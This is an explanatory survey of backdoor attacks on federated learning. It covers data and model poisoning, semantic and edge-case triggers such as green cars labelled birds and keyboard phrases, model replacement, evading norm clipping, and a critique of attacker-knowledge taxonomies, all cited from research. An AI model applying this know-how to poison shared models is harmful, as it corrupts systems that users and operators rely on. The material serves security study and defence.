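# What an attacker must know to backdoor federated learning, and what that knowledge costs

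## How federated learning works and how a backdoor enters it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate owners do not share. For example, phones that run the same keyboard app can train a next-word predictor together while the messages people type stay on the phones. Each participant, or client, trains the shared model on its own data and returns only the resulting change to the model. A central server combines the changes from many clients. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) at Google proposed and named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, for data too private or too large to collect in one place. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google now uses it in its Gboard keyboard and that Apple and Meta run systems of their own.

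Federated learning is designed so that the server never sees the training data. The server therefore cannot check the data or whether a client trained on it honestly. An attacker who takes over some of the clients can exploit this to plant hidden behaviour in the shared model.

### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a survey by researchers from 25 institutions, divides a typical round into five steps.

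1. The server picks some clients at random from those available. A phone may count as available only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The server sends these clients the current shared model, the global model, along with a program for training it.
3. Each client runs the program on its own data. The program usually performs stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model's numerical parameters a little at a time so as to reduce its errors on small batches of examples.
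4. The server collects the clients' updates and combines them. It ignores clients that drop out or answer too late.
5. The server applies the combined update to the global model, and the next round starts from the result.

The server's method of combining updates is its aggregation rule. The standard one is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues introduced. In a form equivalent to the one that Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) give in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, it reads

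$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta \sum_{k \in S_t} p_k \, \Delta w_t^k, \qquad p_k = \frac{n_k}{N_t}$$

Here $w_t$ is the global model's parameters at the start of round $t$, and $w_{t+1}$ is its parameters after the round. $S_t$ is the set of clients the server picked for the round, and $k$ is any one of them. Client $k$ holds $n_k$ training examples, all the clients in the round together hold $N_t$, and $p_k$ is client $k$'s share of that total. For example, three clients with 100, 100 and 200 examples would have shares of a quarter, a quarter and a half. Client $k$'s update, $\Delta w_t^k$, is its parameters after local training minus the parameters it received. The server learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the global model moves. When $\eta$ is 1, the new global model is the average of the clients' locally trained models, weighted by $p_k$.

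A client usually makes many small adjustments to the model before it reports back, which is how FedAvg reduces communication. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than with a method that synchronises after every step. Working locally also means that the server cannot observe much of the computation.

### Backdoors, triggers and attack success rate

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker has chosen and that appears only on certain inputs, while the model otherwise works normally. The trigger is whatever in the input sets it off. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) brought the idea into federated learning with an example that later papers have often reused. The example uses CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, 30 of which show green cars. The attacker labels green cars as birds so that the global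 model will do the same, while still recognising every other car as a car.

This is a semantic backdoor, because the trigger is a natural feature of the scene and nobody has to alter the photograph. The same team built semantic backdoors for text, where the trigger is the opening of a sentence. After "pasta from Astoria is", for example, the keyboard model should suggest "delicious". A trigger-pattern backdoor depends instead on an artificial mark, such as a small block of pixels in the corner of an image. The attacker adds the mark to training images and must add it again to every image the finished model is meant to misclassify. A pattern can therefore work on any image the attacker can alter, while a semantic backdoor works on ordinary people's unaltered inputs, but only on those that have the feature. Bagdasaryan and colleagues consider the semantic kind more dangerous at scale, and give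 the example of a car's vision model that reads a particular advertisement as a stop sign, which would not require the attacker to alter any billboards.

Untargeted poisoning has the cruder aim of lowering the model's overall accuracy. A client can attempt it by sending random numbers, or by reversing the sign of its update to move the model the wrong way. Any ordinary accuracy test reveals this damage, whereas a backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged and the defender generally does not know which inputs to test, as Sun and colleagues point out. However, Avent and colleagues observe that a backdoor tied to a feature present in every test example amounts to an untargeted attack.

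The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered test inputs that receive the attacker's output}}{\text{all triggered test inputs}}$$

Researchers report the attack success rate next to main-task accuracy, the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets right. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) says that most attack designs count as successful only if both numbers are high. *FAROS* (2026), a paper on a defence, uses the same two conditions in its threat model, calling them effectiveness and stealthiness.

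Success rates need careful reading. Even a failed attack often scores above zero. In the pixel-pattern experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the attacker wanted images labelled as birds, and a tenth of CIFAR-10 images are birds, so a rate of 10% meant that the attack had failed completely. The test set can also lack variety. For each of their semantic image backdoors, the same team measured success on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of three held-out photographs. Later rounds of honest training can wear a backdoor away, so the success rate also depends on when researchers measure it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues regard an attack as successful if the backdoor works well for even one round, while Sun and colleagues also plot a running average over the rounds. A backdoor that fades quickly could look strong by the first measure and weak by the second.

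### Where data poisoning and model poisoning act

Suppose an attacker controls one of the phones that the server has picked for a round of keyboard training. In data poisoning, the attacker adds sentences about pasta from Astoria to the phone's stored text before local training starts. The phone then runs the server's program unchanged, so its update $\Delta w_t^k$ is the correct result of training on bad data.

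In model poisoning, the attacker interferes with the training or with the update. The attacker can change the number of passes over the data, the learning rate, or the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces). The attacker can also overwrite $\Delta w_t^k$ after training, before the phone sends it. Nguyen and colleagues note that a client can also lie about $n_k$, the size of its dataset, to gain weight in the average.

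Many backdoor attacks combine poisoned data, to teach the backdoor, with altered training, to make it survive. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 15 poisoning attacks and 17 defences, calls these hybrid attacks. Fewer attacks in the research literature use poisoned data alone, because averaging with honest clients' updates dilutes what one client contributes.

Avent and colleagues treat data poisoning as a special case of model poisoning, because it always ends in a changed update. In 2019 they conjectured that model poisoning is the stronger attack, but knew of no formal proof. They also noted that altering the data a device collects may be much easier than taking over its training software, so an attacker might be able to poison data on far more clients.

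Both routes give the attacker control only over the compromised clients. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' account, the attacker does not control the aggregation rule or how honest clients train. Most of the literature also assumes an honest server, since whoever controls the server could plant a backdoor directly.

### Cross-device and cross-silo federations

A compromised client can act only in the rounds for which the server picks it, and how often that happens depends on who the clients are. A cross-device federation has very many consumer devices as clients. Avent and colleagues give typical orders of magnitude: a million to ten billion devices, 50 to 5,000 of them in each round, and 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. Any one phone will probably take part once, if at all. A cross-silo federation joins a few organisations, such as hospitals or banks, that cannot pool their records.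 Huang, Huang and Liu (2022), in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, say there are usually no more than a hundred. These clients are almost always available, and most take part in every round. An attacker who compromises one hospital in a federation of twenty has a compromised fraction (the share of all clients under the attacker's control) of 5% and can take part in nearly every round. One compromised phone among ten million gives a fraction of only 0.00001%.

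In the cross-device case, the number of compromised clients in each round depends on chance. If the attacker controls a fraction $\epsilon$ of all clients and the server picks $m$ clients per round, a round includes $\epsilon m$ compromised clients on average. Sun and colleagues ran experiments on handwritten digits from 3,383 writers, with 30 clients per round. A compromised fraction of 3.3% gave them an average of one malicious client per round, and 0.33% gave one every ten rounds. Even at 3.3%, random draws leave a little over a third of rounds with no malicious client. With ten million phones and 1,000 picks per round, an attacker would need to control 1,000 phones to appear once in ten rounds on average.

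Some experiments replace the random draw with a fixed schedule in which the attacker participates at regular intervals. Sun and colleagues found that attacks were slightly more effective on the fixed schedule. They used it for the rest of their tests, partly to give the attacker an advantage.

### Secure aggregation

An update can reveal private information even though the raw data never leaves the phone. Many language models have parameters that belong to individual words, so an update shows which words the user typed. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a protocol that lets the server learn only the sum of the updates. Each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. If two phones hold the values 5 and 7 and share the mask 20, they send 25 and −13,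 and the server still gets 12. The real protocol uses whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, so a masked update looks like random noise.

A phone that drops out halfway would leave its masks in the sum, so the clients hold encrypted shares of one another's secrets, which the server can use to reconstruct and remove the leftover masks. The protocol works even if up to a third of the clients drop out, and it uses somewhat less than twice the usual traffic. Google has used a later, more efficient version to train Gboard language models and the text-selection feature in Android, according to Daly and colleagues.

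Secure aggregation also prevents the server from detecting that an update is malicious or tracing it to a sender, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues stress. *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019) describes a version of the protocol that keeps honest clients' updates secret even when an adversary controls up to a third of the devices, but the masks don't verify that the updates they hide are honest.

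### What the server can do to defend itself

The main defences act when the server combines the updates. Norm clipping scales down any update whose overall size exceeds a limit $M$, so with a limit of 5, an update of size 10 shrinks by half and an update of size 4 is unchanged. The server can also add random noise to the combined, clipped updates to blur any one client's influence. Enough noise gives differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one client's data can affect the result. Krum keeps only the update that lies closest to its nearest neighbours. Multi-Krum selects several updates this way and averages them.

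*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that averaging alone offers no protection against malicious updates. One malicious participant who knows the other updates can choose its own to make the average, weighted or not, equal any value. The paper also introduces Krum, which avoids this if the number of updates $n$ and the number of malicious ones $f$ satisfy $2f + 2 < n$. Practitioners often prefer Multi-Krum because it performs better, although the first proof of its robustness came only in February 2026, in *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026).

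Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee has two limits that matter for backdoors. It assumes that honest updates are independent draws from the same distribution, which is not true of phones whose owners type different things. It also covers only whether training converges towards a good model, and a model can converge to high accuracy and still contain a backdoor.

Secure aggregation further limits the choice of defenses. Krum and Multi-Krum must compare individual updates, which secure aggregation hides, while adding noise requires only the sum of the updates. Clipping can run on the client, but a compromised client could skip it unless it must prove cryptographically that its update is within the limit. Sun and colleagues described efficient proofs of this kind as an active research problem.

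### Three things an attacker may know or control

Published attacks make different assumptions about the attacker's knowledge or control of the training data, the local training process, and the server's defence. A weak attacker can change only the data on compromised clients and knows neither the current global model nor the defence. A strong attacker sees the global model and controls local training and the update. The attacker in *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026), for instance, has complete control of the compromised clients' data and training but does not know whether the server runs any defence. A defence-aware attacker also knows whether there is a defence. Sun and colleagues assume that the attacker even knows the exact clipping limit $M$.

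Someone who takes over a phone's training software gets the data, the training process and a copy of the global model, which the server sends out at the start of each round. The defence mostly runs on the server, so the attacker has to learn about it some other way, except for any part, such as clipping, that is in the program the phone receives.

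## What black-box, white-box and no-box mean for a federated attacker

Outside federated learning, a black-box attacker can give a model inputs and read its outputs, and a white-box attacker can also read its parameters. A federated attacker also takes part in the training, and many researchers have stretched both terms to cover what the attacker can change as well as what it can see. The same attacker can therefore be black-box in one paper and white-box in another, so a defender cannot tell from the label alone what to protect.

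### Seeing the model and changing it

An attacker's knowledge is what the attacker can see, which may include the global model's parameters, its architecture (how its layers fit together), the training settings, other clients' data, the aggregation rule and any defence. An attacker's capability is what the attacker can change, which may be the data on compromised clients, the way those clients train, or the updates they send.

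Suppose three people try to interfere with a phone keyboard. The first types sentences about pasta from Astoria into an unmodified app, which changes the training data but reveals only the words the model suggests. The second copies the model file out of the app and reads the parameters, but does not change the training. The third replaces the software that trains the model, and so can send any update and also read the global model, because training starts from it. Controlling the training therefore includes access to the model, but neither reading the model nor controlling the data gives control of the training.

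Many definitions don't separate what an attacker knows from what it can do. In the survey *On the Security & Privacy in Federated Learning* (2021), a black-box attacker can only query the model, while a white-box attacker can use or modify any of several items, including the model's weights, the local dataset, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. "White-box" therefore covers both a client that only reads the weights and one that rewrites its whole training procedure.

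An attacker can also have white-box access during training but only black-box access afterwards. In *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026), where the triggers are natural-looking edits to photographs, the malicious clients choose their own examples, labels and training objective. The only limit is that each update must have the correct shape. Once the model is in use, the attacker can only show it inputs, such as a grey-haired person in sunglasses standing in front of a camera.

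### Three sets of labels

*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) defines black-box and white-box by what the attacker can do. The paper introduced edge-case backdoors, which target inputs that are rare in the training data. For example, the attacker might teach an image classifier to label photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. The black-box attacker replaces the data on a compromised device, which then trains as usual, so this is data poisoning. The white-box attacker can send the server any model.

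The white-box label covers two attacks with different requirements. In the first, the attacker replaces standard local training with an algorithm that keeps the poisoned model within a fixed distance of the global model. In the second, the attacker also enlarges the update to cancel out the honest clients' contributions. This requires knowing the total number of training examples held by the clients in the round, because each client's weight in the average depends on it. The label does not show whether an attack requires that total or whether the attacker knows the server's clipping limit, although the team suggests that limit as a natural choice for the fixed distance.

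Nguyen and colleagues define three types of attacker in their survey of backdoor attacks. A black-box attacker knows nothing about the model and can only replace local data. A white-box attacker can manipulate the training data and the parameters of local training. A full-box attacker controls the whole local process and can replace the training protocol, for instance by adding a separate training step that learns how to make the triggers. Only the black-box definition covers what the attacker knows as well as what the attacker can do.

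The survey sorts 16 published attacks by these labels: three black-box, nine white-box and four full-box. Several placements are hard to predict from the definitions:

- Model replacement, in which the attacker enlarges the finished update, counts as white-box. Someone who can do that can send any update, which is at least as much control as the full-box definition describes.
- PoisonGAN counts as full-box, although the survey lists data poisoning as its only main technique. It uses the shared model to train a generator of fake examples.
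- The edge-case attack counts as black-box, although two of the three versions in the original paper replace the local training.

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, keep knowledge and capability on separate scales. The team, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google, designed its scheme for untargeted poisoning, but its questions about access apply equally to backdoors. It has four scales:

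- **Knowledge of the model.** A no-box attacker does not know the global model's architecture, parameters or outputs, which is less than a black-box attacker knows. A white-box attacker sees the parameters and outputs in every round for which the server picks at least one compromised client.
- **Knowledge of the data.** An attacker with full knowledge can read every client's data. An attacker with partial knowledge can read only the compromised clients' data.
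- **Access to devices.** A model poisoner breaks into the device and alters its updates. A data poisoner changes only the data.
- **Timing.** An offline attacker poisons the clients once, before training starts. An online attacker does so repeatedly and adapts along the way.

| | Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues | Shejwalkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Black-box, white-box | Black-box, white-box, full-box | No-box, white-box |
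| Weakest label | Replaces local data; training runs as usual | Replaces local data; knows nothing about the model | Does not know the model's architecture, parameters or outputs |
| Strongest label | Can send any model | Controls local training and can replace the protocol | Sees the model whenever the server picks a compromised client |
| What the labels describe | Capability | Capability, plus knowledge in the black-box case | Knowledge; capability has its own scale |
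| Other clients' data | Outside the labels | Outside the labels | Full or partial knowledge |
| Timing | Outside the labels | Separate terms: continuous or single-shot | Offline or online |
| Server's defence | Outside the labels | Outside the labels | Outside the labels |

### Why two combinations remain

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that no attacker on a production system could read every client's data, so they assume partial knowledge throughout. The other three scales give eight combinations, and they reject six.

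1. Two combine model poisoning with no-box knowledge, offline or online. These contradict themselves, because anyone who can alter the updates has broken into the device and can read the model there.
2. Three combine white-box knowledge with something weaker than online model poisoning: offline data poisoning, online data poisoning or offline model poisoning. To see the current model in most rounds, an attacker must break into a large number of devices. Anyone who has done so would choose online model poisoning, which is stronger.
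3. One combines no-box knowledge with online data poisoning. An attacker who cannot see the current model cannot adapt the poisoned data to it.

This leaves no-box offline data poisoning and white-box online model poisoning. The team expects the data poisoner to reach more clients because data poisoning doesn't require a break-in.

The first rejection follows from how local training works. The second is weaker because it assumes that an attacker can see the model only by controlling the devices that train it. If there is an easier way to get a useful copy, white-box data poisoning becomes reasonable again. The third assumes that the attacker receives no signal, but someone typing on an ordinary phone could adapt, slowly and crudely, by noticing that the suggestions had changed and altering the poisoned text.

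The no-box attacker also knows more than the name suggests. This attacker cannot see the global model, but Shejwalkar and colleagues assume knowledge of the server's aggregation rule, and they test attackers who do and do not know the model's architecture. One of their data-poisoning methods trains a stand-in for the global model on the data available to the attacker, and it works less well when the stand-in has the wrong architecture.

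### How the labels fit recent papers

*Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes an attack that updates its trigger as the global model changes. The paper calls the setting black-box because the attacker does not know how the server picks clients, how it combines updates or which defence settings it uses, so the label describes only the attacker's view of the server. On compromised clients, the attacker sets the learning rate and the number of passes, and adds a term to the loss function that keeps the poisoned model close to the global one. For images, the attacker also works out the trigger by running examples through the current global model. All three schemes would class this attacker as at least white-box, and the separate step that trains the trigger fits Nguyen and colleagues' definition of full-box.

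*POLAR* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists the attacker's knowledge item by item, which is more informative. The attack uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards, to choose which layers of the network to poison. The attacker controls fewer than 10% of clients, knows the architecture and the training protocol, and receives the global model in each round, but does not know the other clients' data or updates, or how the server has configured its defence. This attacker is white-box under all three schemes. It also observes the server's feedback on its own updates, which could indirectly reveal something about the defence, and none of the schemes has a category for this.

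Two papers on defences assume an attacker who controls clients but does not know how the server works. *G2uardFL* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) lets the attacker control up to half of all clients, including all their data collection and training, but not know the aggregation process or the defence. It adds that such an attacker could still build a way to probe the server. *FAROS* gives the label "partial-knowledge" to an attacker with full control of the local data and loss function, although most of the description concerns what the attacker can do, not what it knows.

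*Coward* (2025), another defence paper, assumes an attacker who cannot "directly access the global model" but can submit arbitrary malicious models. Under Shejwalkar and colleagues' rule, this combination is impossible, because a model poisoner always sees the global model. The quoted phrase probably means that the attacker can change the global model only through updates, which is a limit on capability.

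*SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and assumes that malicious clients cannot alter the prescribed training. They can poison their own data and coordinate, but do not know the defence. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues would call them black-box. The clients fit Nguyen and colleagues' black-box label only if they also know nothing about the model, but the threat model does not restrict their access to it.

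This defence relies heavily on the assumption. Each client must pick out suspicious examples from its own data and train a small generator to imitate them, and the server later uses the combined generators to remove the backdoor. An attacker who controlled the training software could instead send a generator that imitates harmless examples. One formula in the paper is also hard to reconcile with the assumption, because it has malicious clients minimise a loss that puts a separate weight on the triggered examples. A client that trains exactly as prescribed cannot set such a weight, although it could get a similar effect by including more triggered examples in its data.

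### Does taking part give an attacker the model?

The server sends the global model to every client it picks. Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, report that researchers therefore often assume every participant is a white-box attacker, and they themselves consider the black-box setting less relevant to federated learning for the same reason. In *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (2022), white-box means having the knowledge available on the client's side. The survey treats knowledge of the server's aggregation, which goes beyond this, as unrealistic. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments* (2023) notes that the client has its own copy of the model, and that a compromised client can find it by probing its device's memory.

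But that copy may be out of date, so *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) grades access by the age of the model. A black-box attacker has no access, a grey-box attacker can inspect the model from a particular round, and a white-box attacker can inspect it in the current round. The paper regards grey-box as the most general setting for federated learning. Kairouz and colleagues call this middle grade "stale whitebox" and say it arises naturally when an attacker has access to a client that took part in an intermediate round. They reserve full white-box access for cross-silo federations and for attackers with a large pool of devices.

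A short calculation shows how large the pool must be. With a compromised fraction $\epsilon$ and $m$ clients picked per round, the chance that a round includes at least one compromised client is about

$$1 - (1 - \epsilon)^m$$

In a federation that selects 1,000 of its ten million phones each round, an attacker would need to control about 7,000 phones to see the current model in half the rounds.

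Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that, in production, the model a device uses to make predictions is different from the one it is training, so querying the prediction model gives no insight into the one being trained. An ordinary user who takes part in training therefore has no-box access, and must break into the device to get white-box access.

Google's production system fits this account. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes phones training in a background process. Only the phones picked for a round, typically a few hundred, receive the current parameters, and each clears its temporary resources after reporting its update. The server later sends a global model to phones for making predictions. The phone's user never needs to see the copy being trained.

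The two views agree about where the model is but assume different attackers. Most attack papers start with a malicious client whose software the attacker already controls, so the attacker can read the model whenever the server sends it. A person who types poisoned text into a normal phone is also a participant, but has no access to the software that receives the model. On phones, then, white-box access requires control of the training software, not just participation.

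The no-box label understates what some ordinary users can learn. The argument about two models rules out learning from the deployed model's predictions, but an attacker can also extract the model itself. Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, extracted the next-word model from Google's Gboard app. They obtained its design, including a dictionary of 9,502 words and a recurrent layer of 670 units, and its parameter values, which they used as the starting global model in their own experiments. They were studying privacy, but a would-be backdoor attacker could extract the model in the same way, even if the server never picked the attacker's phone.

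An extracted model gives the attacker the architecture and an older set of parameters, which the no-box attacker lacks by definition. It does not show the current state of training, so the attacker does not have full white-box access. This level of knowledge is close to Li and colleagues' grey-box grade. Extraction also weakens the second rejection in Shejwalkar and colleagues' argument, since the attacker gets a model without controlling many devices. How much an old copy helps would depend on how far training has progressed since the developer released it.

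Special hardware can also restrict what an attacker sees after breaking in. *Pelta* (2023) uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that other software on the device cannot read, to hide parts of the model from a compromised client, which creates a restricted white-box setting. Pelta protects finished models against inputs designed to fool them, and its experiments do not cover backdoors. In 2022, Suliman and Leith knew of no real-world federated system that used such hardware.

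Google's system uses a different safeguard, Android's remote attestation, which helps ensure that only genuine devices and apps take part. Unlike hidden layers, which limit what an attacker can see, attestation limits what an attacker can change. Neither prevents someone from typing poisoned text into a genuine phone. Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues acknowledge that content farms could use uncompromised phones to steer a model, but leave this problem outside their paper's scope.

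In a cross-silo federation, a hospital trains on its own computers and takes part in most rounds. An administrator of those computers could read a nearly current model throughout training. A clerk who can only add patient records is in the same position as the person typing on the phone.

### Rating an attacker from weak to strong

A clearer description drops the box labels and rates the attacker separately on the training data, the local process and the defence.

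| | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Can change the compromised clients' data and knows only that data | Also knows something about the honest clients' data, such as which inputs are rare | Can also read the honest clients' data |
| Local process | Clients train as prescribed; the attacker does not see the global model | Can read some version of the model or change some training settings, but cannot send any update at will | Can read the current model whenever the server picks a compromised client, and can send any update |
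| Defence | Does not know which defence the server runs, if any | Knows the aggregation rule or type of defence, or gets feedback on the updates sent | Knows the defence and its settings |

The local-process row combines knowledge with capability because an attacker who controls the training software can also see the model. The intermediate grade covers attackers who have one without the other, such as one who has extracted an old model from an app. A weak attacker is graded weak in all three rows. A strong attacker is graded strong in the local-process row, and the strongest also knows the defence and its settings.

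The same scale can then describe attackers whose original labels conflict or are missing:

| Attacker | Data | Local process | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-box offline data poisoner (Shejwalkar and colleagues) | Weak | Weak | Intermediate |
| White-box online model poisoner (Shejwalkar and colleagues) | Weak | Strong | Intermediate; strong in tests where the attacker knows the clipping limit |
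| Black-box edge-case attacker (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues) | Intermediate | Weak | Not specified |
| "Black-box" attacker with a changing trigger (Wang, Wang and colleagues) | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| POLAR attacker (Yu, Wu and colleagues) | Weak | Strong | Intermediate, through feedback |
| G2uardFL attacker (Yu, Ma and colleagues) | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| SCRUB-FL attacker (Wehbi and colleagues) | Weak | Weak | Weak |

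The two attackers described as black-box in their own papers differ most in how much they control the local process. The edge-case attacker has little control over it but needs examples that are rare across the federation, while the attacker with the changing trigger controls the whole client. The POLAR and G2uardFL attackers have the same control over the client and differ only in the feedback that POLAR's attacker receives.

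The ratings do not include the size of the attack. Kairouz and colleagues also ask whether compromised clients can work together, how often they take part, and whether the attacker can adapt during training. They note that an attacker with a single client may be insignificant in a cross-device federation but could have an enormous impact in a cross-silo one. Comparing two attacks therefore also requires the compromised fraction and participation rate for each.

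## What the attacker must know about the training data

A backdoor attacker needs training data for two purposes. Some examples teach the hidden behaviour, and others keep the model accurate on ordinary inputs so that nobody notices. Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022), in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, write the basic attack as a search for the model parameters $\theta$ that minimise the sum of two losses:

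$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(D_b, \theta) + \mathcal{L}(D_c, \theta)$$

The set $D_b$ holds backdoored examples with the attacker's labels, and $D_c$ holds clean examples with correct labels. In the keyboard case, $D_b$ would be the sentences about pasta from Astoria and $D_c$ the phone owner's ordinary messages. Without the term for $D_c$, the attacker's model could lose accuracy on its normal task. This matters most in model replacement, where the attacker's model almost becomes the next global model, so its errors carry over. In plain data poisoning, averaging dilutes the errors along with the backdoor.

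Published attacks assume one or more of four positions on data:

- The attacker has the compromised clients' own data. This is the least that any attacker with a real client has, and it can serve as $D_c$. It may be small or one-sided, because one phone or one hospital does not see everything that the federation sees.
- The attacker has samples from the general task distribution, meaning data like that of the whole federation. Sun and colleagues assume this and concede that such data may be harder to obtain in practice. Photographs of common objects are easy to download, but hospital scans are not.
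- The attacker knows something about what honest clients hold. This helps in choosing a target that honest training will not correct, and in predicting which parts of a malicious update honest clients will overwrite.
- The attacker has no task data at all, and trains fake clients on unrelated or random material.

An attacker with several clients must also decide whether they train on the same data. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested two attacks designed to make backdoors last, Neurotoxin and Chameleon, in *BackFed*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences. They found that how well the attacks worked depended on whether the malicious clients shared one dataset. With different datasets, the clients' updates pointed in different directions and altered more of the model, including parts that honest clients also use, so honest training erased the backdoor more easily. *BackFed* gives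 each malicious client its own data by default, while several earlier papers gave them all the same data. An attacker who controls the devices could copy one dataset to all of them, so shared data is plausible for a strong attacker.

### Why rare inputs make good targets

Honest clients can remove a backdoor without knowing it exists. Suppose an attacker trains the model to mislabel green cars. If many honest clients hold photographs of green cars labelled "car", each round of their training moves the model back towards the correct label. Honest updates don't directly counteract the attacker's label if no other client has such photographs.

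Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues turned this into a definition. Let $P_X$ be the distribution of the task's inputs. A set of labelled examples $\mathcal{D}_{\text{edge}}$ is a *p*-edge-case example set if, for some small $p > 0$,

$$P_X(x) \le p \quad \text{for every } (x, y) \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{edge}}$$

The attacker must therefore choose rare inputs but can give them any label, including a wrong one. The team excludes inputs with zero probability because a defender can more easily recognise an input that does not belong to the task.

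The same paper gives a geometric reason to keep backdoor inputs away from ordinary ones. Suppose the attacker changes the weights of only one layer of a fully connected network. Let $x_i$ be a backdoor input and $x_j$ an ordinary input, both as they arrive at that layer, and let $\Delta$ be the change in the weights. The layer's output for the ordinary input must stay the same, so $\Delta x_j = 0$. Its output for the backdoor input must move by some amount $s_i$ that produces the wrong answer, so $\Delta x_i = s_i$. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $\Delta(x_i - x_j) = s_i$, and therefore

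$$\|\Delta\| \ge \frac{\|s_i\|}{\|x_i - x_j\|}$$

Halving the distance between the two inputs doubles the minimum change in the weights, and norm clipping restricts larger changes more easily. The argument depends on distance, though, and a rare input can still closely resemble common ones.

An attacker needs a way to tell which inputs are rare. The team's method passes ordinary examples through a trained classifier, records the outputs of its second-to-last layer, and fits a statistical model to them that estimates how probable any candidate input is. The attacker needs task samples and a classifier whose inner layers they can read, but doesn't need other clients' data. In their experiments, the researchers chose the rare inputs by hand. An attacker could do the same by guessing that few other users write about a particular film director, but the guess could be wrong.

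### The edge-case experiments

Wang and colleagues tested their backdoors on five tasks:

| Task | Clients in total / per round | Edge-case inputs | Attacker's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 200 / 10 | Southwest Airlines planes | Truck |
| EMNIST handwritten digits | 3,383 / 30 | 7s from old Swedish church records | 1 |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,000 / 10 | People in traditional Cretan costume | A randomly chosen class |
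| Sentiment140 tweets | 1,948 / 10 | Positive tweets about the director Yorgos Lanthimos | Negative |
| Reddit next-word prediction | 80,000 / 100 | Sentences about Athens | A word that makes the sentence negative |

These sets are small. For the plane backdoor, the team took 245 photographs from an image search, used 196 for training and 49 for testing, and then enlarged both sets by rotating the images. The tweet backdoor used 200 tweets for training and 120 for testing. The Reddit attacker's data contained the backdoor sentence 100 times, and the team tested the model on the same data. That test measures whether the model memorised the sentence, but gives little evidence of whether it would respond to a differently worded one. Dao and colleagues found the same overlap between training and test data in the work that introduced Neurotoxin.

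In the data-poisoning version, the attacker mixes edge-case examples with ordinary ones, and the proportion matters. On CIFAR-10, the attack was weak when the mix had too few edge-case examples, which the team says may explain why earlier data-poisoning attacks failed. The main text reports that a set made up only of edge-case examples was also weak, but in an appendix that extends the test to digits and tweets, the pure set worked slightly better in one case. However, pure sets also moved the model further from its starting point, which makes an update more conspicuous. The attacker therefore benefits from having ordinary task data even when the backdoor does not depend on it.

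The main experiments assume that no honest client holds any edge-case examples. The researchers also tried giving honest clients 0%, 50% or 90% of the edge-case set, correctly labeled, and the attacker the rest. The attack weakened on all five tasks as the honest clients' share grew, though it was still relatively strong at 50%. They believe that honest clients' training on the correct labels erases the backdoor.

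Splitting a fixed set this way changes both how many examples the honest clients hold and how many the attacker can train on, so when honest clients hold 90%, the attacker has only 10%. A version of the Reddit test comes closer to separating the two effects. The researchers spread a positive version of the backdoor sentence among the 80,000 honest clients, 40,000 times for the 50% setting and 72,000 times for the 90% setting. One attacker appears in every tenth round of ten clients, and the test measures how well the backdoor survives when contradicting text is common.

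The experiments also fit the definition only loosely, because it describes inputs that are rare in the federation, while the team's examples were absent from the standard datasets. CIFAR-10, for instance, contains no Southwest planes. A real federation of phones might contain many, and then the 50% and 90% settings would be better guides than the headline results.

### Common and varied targets

Sun and colleagues studied an attacker who wanted the model to read 7s as 1s, but only 7s written by certain people, whom they call target clients. Each client held about 100 digit images from one writer, and honest clients were bound to hold some of the targeted 7s, correctly labeled. The attacker had examples of the target writers' 7s and samples from the general distribution, which is more knowledge of the data than most setups assume.

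The team then varied the number of target clients between 10, 20, 30 and 50, with updates limited to a norm of 10. Thirty target clients meant about 300 images. The backdoor was harder to fit when there were more target clients. The researchers give two reasons. A model of fixed size has more handwriting styles to learn without losing its normal accuracy, and honest clients have more correct examples to repair it with. The experiment does not show how much each contributes.

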